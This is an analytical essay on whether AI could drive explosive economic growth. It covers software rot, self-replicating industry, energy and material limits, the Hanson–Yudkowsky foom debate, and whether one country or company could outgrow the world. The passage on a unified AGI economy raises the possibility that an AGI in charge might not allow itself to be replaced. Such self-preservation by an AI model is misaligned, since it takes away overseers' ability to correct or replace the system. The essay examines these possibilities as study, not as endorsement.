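| Case | Cost of a rewrite (days) | Extra cost of each later change (days) | Changes before replacement | Average cost of a change (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 0.01 | 200 | 3.0 |
| Complexity grows four times as fast | 200 | 0.04 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Rewrites cost a hundredth as much | 2 | 0.01 | 20 | 1.2 |
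| Both | 2 | 0.04 | 10 | 1.4 |

If software becomes easy enough to rewrite, messy code could become a minor problem for AI developers, because they wouldn't have to maintain it for long. This assumes that each new version doesn't simply copy the old architecture.

Some systems are harder to replace than software. Nobody can run a new tax code beside the old one and compare the results, as developers can with a program, and people have made long-term plans around the old code. A firm staffed by AI falls somewhere in between. Its owner could rewrite every internal procedure and retrain the staff within days, but customers, suppliers and regulators would still rely on the old arrangements.

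Fast growth could also speed up rot. In Hanson's account, a system rots because people keep changing it, so how far it has rotted depends more on the number of changes than on its age in years. A legal system that now takes 200 years to become unmanageable might take only 20 in a machine society that changed ten times as fast.

### One system for the whole economy

If decayed systems disappear mainly because competitors replace them, a system without competitors could keep decaying. Hanson raises this concern about world government and other global institutions, such as worldwide professional associations. They face little outside competition, and if they also suppressed internal critics, they could last very long while working worse and worse. He thinks this decay might eventually outweigh all sources of progress.

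Hanson cites research showing that industries innovate much less when very few firms dominate them. He also blames strict, internationally coordinated regulation for the rising costs of nuclear power. These examples make the concern plausible, but they come from single industries inside a larger competitive economy, so they don't show what would happen to a whole world under one system.

A world government could also decide to stop changing. Hanson imagines global agencies that notice each adaptation makes them harder to run and forbid further ones. Callard is not convinced that this would be bad, because a society that stayed the same might be peaceful and keep its institutions in good order. But it would give up most of its growth.

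The same argument applies to Wei Dai's proposal that copies of one AGI could run an entire economy. The copies would need much less supervision because they would share the same aims, but no rival could take over from a division that had become slow to change. If every division relied on the same central design, changing that design would mean changing all of them at once.

One possible solution is the method of Dohare and colleagues, which keeps a single network adaptable by renewing the parts that contribute least. The owner of a unified economy could similarly have several versions of each division compete and replace the worst. That would require a reliable measure of which parts were failing, and someone with the power to replace the central AGI if it had decayed. An AGI in charge of everything might not allow itself to be replaced.

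*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes an alternative in which many AIs compete and cooperate, perhaps copying themselves until they reach the limit of the available energy and then facing strong selection. A system that had become hard to change would probably not last long under those conditions. But competition also wastes a lot of resources, as Hanson accepts. Animals, for example, spend much of their energy hunting, hiding and running away. A unified economy could avoid such waste and grow faster for a while, then fall behind a competitive one as its central design aged. If the unified economy covered the whole world, no competitive economy would be left to overtake it.

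## Factories, energy and physical limits

A machine society would still need factories, materials and power, however well it organised itself. These needs affect how fast it could expand and for how long.

### Machines that make machines

As with copied workers, an industrial system that makes its own parts grows faster the less equipment it needs for a given output. In an economy with a single industry that reinvests everything it makes, the fastest possible growth rate is

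growth = (1 − m − w) / k

Here m is the share of output that production uses up as materials and power, w is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the value of the equipment needed to produce one dollar of output a year. If m is 0.5, w is 0.1 and k is 0.6, output grows at a continuous rate of 67 percent a year and doubles in just over a year. If each dollar of output needed twice as much equipment, w would also double, and output would take nearly three years to double.

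An economy has hundreds of industries that supply one another. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applied his method to US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder calculated that physical output could double about once a year if AI and robots did all the work and technology otherwise stood still. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, and extra factories would have no workers to run them.

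Binder's fuller calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, gives these doubling times:

| How intensively factories run | If the economy reinvests everything | If people consume a little under half |
|---|---|---|
| As in an emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

Even the slowest of these is equivalent to growth of 37 percent a year. But the figures measure physical output, mostly machinery, metals and buildings. GDP could grow more slowly as such goods became cheap.

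The calculation assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of four people and that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the work of 130. If both cost ten times as much, output would still double in just over two years with factories running as they do now. Erdil and Besiroglu's model was far more sensitive to the price of AI workers, largely because it assumed that the economy saved only 20 percent of its output.

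Forethought also estimates that physical capital would double in about a year once AI could do all human work. Both estimates assume full automation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Averages for whole industries could also hide a bottleneck. One reader of Binder's calculation argued that advanced chips might limit growth, perhaps after a few doublings, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He accepted, though, that his data on broad industries might hide a chip bottleneck.

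### Construction times

A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, and six to nine at best, according to the Epoch AI study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). In most Western countries it takes two years or more.

Construction time matters more when the economy grows fast, because the materials in an unfinished building could have been producing more machines. Binder accounts for this by multiplying the capital in a building by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate and T is the average time between adding materials and finishing the building. T is about half the construction time, since builders add materials gradually. If a building takes a year and the economy grows at a continuous rate of 59 percent a year, the building counts as 34 percent more capital than it would with no wait.

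Buildings and other structures make up about half of the capital. A rough version of the same calculation suggests that output would double every 16 months instead of every 14 if every structure took two years to build, and every 20 months if every structure took four. Growth could therefore remain fast despite slow construction, as long as the economy can start enough projects at once.

These figures apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. Today's economy makes few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build more, so Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

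Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots the world could make if demand surged at the end of 2027:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | More ambitious but plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

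The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each robot needs 20 to 40 of them. Current world production would support at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any reducers. A single robot maker could get more by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole can't exceed that limit until more reducer factories open.

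If each humanoid robot did the work of four people, building ten million a year would add the equivalent of 40 million workers each year, or about 1 percent of the world's workforce. A robot boom could therefore be well under way before it changed world output much. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building more robots. Including that could make the expansion much faster in later years.

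### Power and materials

Energy is the slowest industry to reproduce itself, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*. A power source cannot multiply faster than it generates the energy used to build it. With current solar technology, electricity generation would take about 1.6 years to make up for everything that went into it, and the whole economy could double every 17 months at best.

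Much of a solar panel's material is there to make it last for decades. A system designed to last one year could take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it, even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Its capacity could double in ten days to a month, after accounting for the factories that make the panels and the delays between production steps. This design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

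Cheap energy alone would not let the rest of the economy double that fast. In Binder's model with today's energy technology, making all energy free raises the maximum continuous growth rate only from 115 to 150 percent a year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Robots and chips could be even harder to speed up because their supply chains are longer.

Some algae double in a couple of hours, which shows that much faster reproduction is physically possible. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) treats the speed at which organisms reproduce as an upper bound for machines. A reader objected that it should be a lower bound, because evolution may not have found the fastest design. But algae don't generate electricity or move energy over long distances, so they are a poor guide to how fast an industrial economy could copy itself.

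Oil would run short early, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what is left. Switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth but not stop it.

Metals would last longer. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so a larger capital stock requires new mining. Growth of 30 percent a year would make the economy ten times as large in nine years. Mines would then need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne because the remaining ore would be poorer. In rock with less than about 0.1 percent copper, extraction could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses and makes up about 8 percent of Earth's crust.

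### How long energy use could grow

People use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), while 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth, according to Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it will match that sunlight after

ln(174,000/18) / ln(1 + g) years.

The table also includes two other limits: the roughly 6,000 TW that solar panels covering all the world's land would supply, and the Sun's total output of about 380 trillion TW.

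| Growth in energy use (% a year) | Years to reach solar power from all land | Years to match all sunlight reaching Earth | Years to match the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 293 | 463 | 1,550 |
| 10 | 61 | 96 | 322 |
| 30 | 22 | 35 | 117 |

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so Forethought suggests that an economy could expand enormously by collecting energy in space. But at 30 percent annual growth, even capturing the Sun's entire output would allow only another 82 years of growth.

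Energy use can grow more slowly than output. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, puts the recent fall in energy used per dollar of output at about 1 percent a year. If that ratio fell by 5 percent a year while output grew by 30 percent a year, energy use would match the sunlight reaching Earth after 43 years, compared with 35 years if energy use grew as fast as output.

Waste heat could become a problem sooner, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Naudé's formula, which leaves out climate feedbacks, implies that about 1,700 TW of extra heat would warm Earth by one degree Celsius. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would produce that much heat in 17 years.

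Naudé also calculates when the oceans would boil if superintelligent AI raised economic growth to 35 percent a year. He gets 26 years, but his own assumptions imply about 30. He treats all energy as additional heat, which is right for nuclear power or energy beamed from space. Solar panels on the ground would cause much less warming because they mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, but there would eventually be no room for more of them.

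### Hanson's atoms and Vinding's forecast

Some growth could continue without more energy, so *Limits to growth* (Hanson, 2009) considers matter instead. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200. The galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to support 10^130 of today's world economies, or about 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

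In *Robin's Atoms* (Econlib, 2009), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that value need not depend on atoms. He imagined a universe with one person and a virtual reality machine in which anything the person thinks of happens. He asked why, if the person finds this as good as reality, we shouldn't call their standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

Hanson doubted that any experience could be worth that much. Suppose the value of income to a person rises with its square root, a common way to represent aversion to risk. Someone at subsistence level would then turn down a guaranteed rise to today's average income, about 20 times higher, for a 1 in 10^69 chance of an income 10^140 times subsistence. Few people would make that choice, so multiplying someone's measured income by 10^140 probably wouldn't improve their life nearly as much as the formula implies.

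To allow for extraordinarily valuable experiences, Holden Karnofsky imagined on his blog Cold Takes a year in which every second was worth as much as the whole world economy, and then supposed that every atom in the galaxy was a person living such a year. At 2 percent growth, the economy would still reach that total value in about 9,000 years.

In *The future of growth*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017) uses Hanson's calculation to argue that growth must eventually fall almost to zero. He points out that at today's pace, each atom in the galaxy would have to support one person's economy after 3,000 years. At 30 percent growth, this would take about 530 years. He also cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that computers doubling in power every two years would reach the theoretical limits of computation within 250 years.

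Vinding doesn't rule out a period of much faster growth first. Hanson has suggested that the economy could one day double every 15 days. At that rate, those 3,000 years of growth would take about eight years, so the economy would reach the physical limits sooner.

Vinding also thinks the period of fastest growth may already have passed. Growth in world output generally sped up with each doubling until about 1965, when it reached about 6 percent a year, but three doublings later it was only about 3 percent. This is much weaker evidence than the physical limits, because one cause of the slowdown is that population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and machines that can be copied would remove that cause.

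### Growth without more energy or matter

Better design can produce more from the same resources, but the room for improvement varies greatly between technologies. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and LED lights are within a factor of three of the limit for white light. A threefold improvement in efficiency would support only about four years of growth at 30 percent a year. Computing has far more room to improve, because Lloyd's theoretical computer is about 10^40 times as powerful as an ordinary one. An economy with a fixed energy supply could therefore keep improving its software, designs and virtual goods long after its factories had become nearly as efficient as physics allows.

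Murphy, a physicist, doubts that such improvements could keep the whole economy growing. Suppose half of all spending goes to physical resources when their supply stops growing. If the economy still grows tenfold each century, the share spent on them falls to 5 percent after one century and 0.5 percent after two. Food and energy would become almost free, although everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He expects the price to stop falling eventually, which would also stop growth in the rest of the economy.

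In economic terms, whether growth can continue depends on the elasticity of substitution between physical resources and everything else, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is below one, growth would stall as Murphy expects, but if it is one or more, better technology could keep raising output. Murphy's argument shows that physical resources probably can't become nearly free while their supply is fixed and people badly need them, but it doesn't establish how large their share of spending would eventually be.

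Farming now accounts for about 1 percent of American output, even though food is essential. Food production rose while that share fell, so the decline doesn't refute Murphy. But if physical resources' share of output could fall from 50 percent to 1 percent, output could grow 50-fold after the supply of those resources stopped growing. This would take 172 years at 2.3 percent growth but only 15 years at 30 percent.

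The two sides also have different periods in mind. In the 1970s, Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* accepted that no trend can continue forever but found no global physical limit close enough to matter for policy. That was reasonable for an economy growing by a few percent a year. At 30 percent a year, the economy would reach limits that now seem centuries away within decades.

If energy use kept pace with output, ten years of 30 percent annual growth would raise energy use to about 250 TW, or 4 percent of what solar panels covering all the world's land could supply. After 20 years, energy use would exceed half of that supply. After 50 years, it would be about 50 times the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. Known physical limits therefore allow a decade or two of explosive growth on Earth, and perhaps longer with better efficiency or energy from space, but they rule out centuries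 of it.

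## Firms, nations and past accelerations as precedents

No rich economy has ever come close to explosive growth, even if physics allows it for a while. Robin Hanson thinks the record of existing organisations is evidence about AI. Firms and nations are far more capable than any one person and already try to improve themselves, but they improve slowly. He therefore gives a low probability to "foom", a nickname for an intelligence explosion in which one small AI project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within weeks or months.

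Hanson accepts that smarter machines could make the whole economy grow much faster. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he expects a transition within the next few centuries, probably caused by AI, that would take about a decade and leave world output doubling every few months. He doubts only that a single project could speed up this much while others did not.

### Hanson's argument against a sudden takeoff

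In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. Brains and computers both do these by combining many specialised parts, so a system that is better at nearly everything needs thousands of better parts. Teams worldwide are already working on those parts, and they usually sell their improvements, which lets others build on them. A project that kept its improvements secret would give up that income.

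Better software can make it easier to write still better software, but Hanson argues that this helps a project's rivals about as much as the project itself. To take over the world, a team with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would have to innovate faster than everyone else put together. He sees nothing that would give it such an advantage.

An earlier essay, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), makes the point by parody. Someone who discovered a general theory of "betterness" could use it to improve their health, their business and the theory itself, and might soon rule the world. Nobody worries about this because no such theory seems to exist, and Hanson thinks "intelligence" is nearly as broad a word. The one exception he allows is removing a handicap, which can improve many abilities at once, as when a sedative wears off.

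Hanson had considered a similar case in *Fund UberTool?* (2008), part of his long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as a book. In it, a company seeks investment for a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. An investor would want to know why these tools should succeed when so many others have not.

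In the 2023 interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson told Hanania that any ordinary corporation is "a superintelligence of sorts". He said investors already put money wherever improvement is cheapest, so an extra dollar earns about the same risk-adjusted return everywhere. He estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world.

Some parts of this argument have held up better than others. Language models improved at a very wide range of tasks when developers trained larger networks on more data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every ability needs its own improvements. Hanson conceded in *Foom Update* (2022) that the design of these systems seemed to matter a good deal. But he also noted that the best systems were only slightly ahead of the second and third best, and the lead in language models has remained easy to challenge. His forecast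 of timing has held up worst. In 2017 he thought AI able to do most jobs was several centuries away unless brain emulation came first, but AI agents already do part of the research at the companies that build them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that people invented farming, science and computers and reinvested the gains for thousands of years, but could never use those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better basic algorithms for thinking. An AI system could use them for all three. No firm or nation has been able to do this. A corporation can hire, train and reorganise its employees, but it can't redesign their brains.

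Another economist argues in Econlib (2013) that even very clever people who study intelligence all their lives don't seem to get any cleverer. The same reply works here, because these people can't apply what they learn to their own neurons.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how extrapolation can fail. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and the reaction grows if k is more than one. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then flattened. Someone who knew only those readings would have expected the same after the next step, but Fermi predicted from the physics that the level would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing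 about 16,000-fold.

Even that was slow, because a few of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should estimate the returns to improving AI directly, though he doesn't claim that AI research behaves like uranium. Nobody understands those returns as well as Fermi understood neutrons.

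This reply considerably weakens Hanson's precedent. The thousands of firms that failed to take off all relied on human brains, so on this question they amount to little more than a single observation. Hanson's own exception may also apply. Human brains have to fit inside a skull, take decades to train and can't be copied. If those limits are handicaps like the sedative, removing them could improve many abilities at once.

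AI progress still might not accelerate, because estimates of the returns to AI software research fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. More than one project might also remove the handicaps, since rivals would be building AI from the same materials.

### Why companies don't run away

Company research already has a feedback loop. Suppose a manufacturer spends $100 million a year on production and pays $40 million for research that cuts this cost by 5 percent. It saves $5 million a year and recovers the $40 million in eight years. A manufacturer ten times as large would save $50 million a year from the same research and recover the money in less than ten months. Large companies should therefore be able to afford more research, grow faster and pull further ahead of smaller ones.

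Firms rarely sustain fast growth because competitors copy their methods, their markets fill up, they become harder to run, and each further 5 percent gain is harder to achieve. AI that improves itself could slow down in the same way, with each generation adding less than the one before.

But humanity also reinvests in research, and its output has kept growing exponentially for two centuries. A single company does a tiny fraction of the world's research. It relies on public science, and its discoveries spread to others through its products and departing staff. A country is large enough to do much of its own research, but it can't easily keep secret what it teaches in its schools. The lack of runaway growth in companies therefore doesn't show that the feedback from research is weak, since the reason may just be that nobody has been able to keep most of the benefit.

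The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over its powers in 1858. It expanded through conquest, trade and taxes rather than by improving its methods faster than anyone else, so it is a better precedent for a company seizing power than for an intelligence explosion.

Econlib offers a more general precedent, that self-reinforcing processes in the real world always level off. Forest fires burn out, and an invasive species eventually fills its territory. Economic growth will surely level off eventually too, for the physical reasons Vinding gives. But the precedent doesn't show at what level growth would stop. A decade of 30 percent annual growth would be an explosion by any ordinary standard, even if growth then flattened.

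### Foraging, farming and industry

The growth of the whole world economy has sped up enormously in the past. In a 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson divided human history into three "growth modes", long periods of roughly exponential growth separated by much shorter transitions. The doubling times are approximate:

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Equivalent growth (% a year) | Speed compared with the mode before |
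|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 225,000 years | 0.0003 | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.08 | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7 | 60 times |

If output doubled every 15 years and another transition sped up growth by 60 to 250 times, output would then double every three weeks to three months. Two transitions are a very small sample for predicting the size of a third. The 15-year figure also overstates current growth, because at today's rate of about 3 percent a year the world economy takes 23 years to double.

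Hanson's explanation of the transitions is more useful than the numbers. In *A History of Foom* (2013), he suggests that growth sped up each time people found a better way to share innovations. Early humans could copy one another's behaviour reliably enough for useful habits to accumulate. In the farming era, long trade routes carried improved seeds and animals to people who didn't need to know how they were bred. Industry had networks of specialists, beginning with amateur scientists who tested farming methods and reported the results in journals and at meetings.

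AI fits this pattern well because every copy of a trained model can already do the job. Hanson made the same point about emulated brains, noting that copying a mind transfers all its learning at once.

He also argues that large parts of the world sped up together in the earlier transitions, which would count against one project leaving everyone else behind. This is only partly right, because small groups have pulled far ahead before, though not within weeks. Modern humans began as a small population in Africa, and the other human species died out. The industrial revolution began in Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, according to Forethought. Britain's lead lasted for decades, until other countries ended it by copying British methods.

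### Kremer's and Roodman's models

Instead of separate modes, some economists see one long acceleration. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains it with a feedback loop. Before modern times, better technology produced more food, and more food led to more people. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population also improves technology faster. The growth rate of population P is then proportional to population itself:

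growth of P = kP

Starting from a population P₀, this gives

P(t) = P₀ / (1 − kP₀t).

Suppose population initially grows by 0.1 percent a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. It would double after 500 years, again after another 250, and again after another 125. After 1,000 years in total, it would be infinite. Kremer found that the growth rate did rise roughly in proportion to population for most of history.

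Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By the time Europeans arrived, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. No one was left on the much smaller Flinders Island. His model predicts this order because larger regions had more potential inventors. The comparison is a rare case in which knowledge could hardly spread between regions, but five regions with very different crops, animals and climates can't prove the theory.

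David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a similar equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Its median forecast was that output would become infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the model leaves something out, not as a literal prediction. The model may also use the wrong type of curve. Ord describes a neglected class of growth paths that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity, and it would be hard to distinguish these from Kremer's using a few dozen rough estimates of ancient output.

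### Weak early data and the slowdown since the 1960s

Researchers estimate world output for dates as early as 5000 BC by inferring population from scattered archaeological evidence and, usually, multiplying it by an assumed income near subsistence. These early output figures are therefore mostly guesses about population. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the evidence for a steady acceleration over thousands of years is weak if we give such figures little weight. The record could instead show a single large acceleration around the industrial revolution. If that acceleration had causes specific to that period, it would give little reason to expect another.

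The recent data are much better, and they contradict the simple models, in which growth rates always rise with size. World population has more than doubled since the early 1960s, but its growth rate has fallen from about 2 percent a year to less than 1 percent. Growth in world output has also slowed over that period.

The usual explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Higher output then no longer led to many more inventors, which broke Kremer's feedback loop. AI workers could be copied, which would restore the loop. If this explanation is right, the slowdown is a good reason not to extend Roodman's curve into the future, but it also supports the theory behind the curve, since growth stopped accelerating when the loop broke. However, economists proposed this explanation only after the slowdown, and the loop has broken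 only once, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Growth that accelerates with size would let a larger economy pull away from a smaller one. Forethought starts by assuming that countries neither trade nor copy one another, and models each one's growth with the same kind of equation as Kremer's. Suppose one bloc has 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world has 40 percent. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc's share has risen to 86 percent. By the time the larger bloc has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent. The lead also widens on Ord's slower paths, where output doesn't become infinite at a finite date, as long as each bloc's growth rate depends on its own size.

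Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already have more than half between them. Forethought calculates that the US share alone would reach about 70 percent if a lead in AI helped the country as much as the industrial revolution helped Britain.

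Leaving the world market would still be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government might accept the loss, or threaten a break to get better terms.

Forethought treats copying as a more serious obstacle because it lets followers catch up. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a published graph of how performance rose with computing time was enough to make similar systems much easier for others to build. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If an American AI system taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, both the robots and the factory that made the next generation would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that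 made American companies richer.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Even then, members of a winning bloc would have reason to worry, because if 51 equal partners out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25.

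### Whether one company could

A single company would have a harder task. In Forethought's scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and buying most of the world's AI chips. Then, before a rival catches up, it has to build more physical capital than everyone else owns.

The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would need nearly nine doublings to overtake it. If the company had nine months before losing its monopoly, its capital would have to double every month. If its capital doubled once a year, the initial rate Forethought expects, it would need almost nine years. It would also have to keep governments from intervening throughout that time.

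Forethought considers this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. It became somewhat less sceptical after publication because a burst of software progress might come first and make factories reproduce faster. A company has one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse sales that would help competitors.

### Which precedents are relevant

The cases differ mainly in whether higher output could pay for more minds and whether rivals could learn what the leader knew:

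| Case | Could output pay for more minds? | Could rivals learn from the leader? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world before the late 1800s | Yes, over generations | No outside rivals | Growth probably accelerated |
| Regions cut off by rising seas | Yes, over generations | Hardly at all | The largest pulled ahead |
| Rich countries since then | Very little | Yes | Steady growth, with followers catching up |
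| Large firms | Yes, by hiring | Mostly | Growth slowed with size |

A machine society could add minds much faster than any premodern society could, and it would have no outside rivals if it covered the whole world. Its closest precedent is therefore the world economy before birth rates fell. However, premodern societies could grow for thousands of years before reaching limits that a machine society might reach within decades.

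Large firms are a better, though still imperfect, precedent for a single AI project, because the project would also have competitors who wanted to copy it. Firms slow down even though they can hire more people, partly because a larger staff is harder to coordinate. Copied AI staff would avoid many of these coordination problems, but the project's secrets would be just as hard to keep as a firm's.

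Rivals who copy a discovery reduce the leader's advantage, but they also put the discovery to work in more places, which can speed up growth in the wider economy. Size alone is a poor predictor of growth. Large firms grow more slowly than small ones, but the same isn't true of countries, and among the isolated regions Kremer studied, the larger ones did better.
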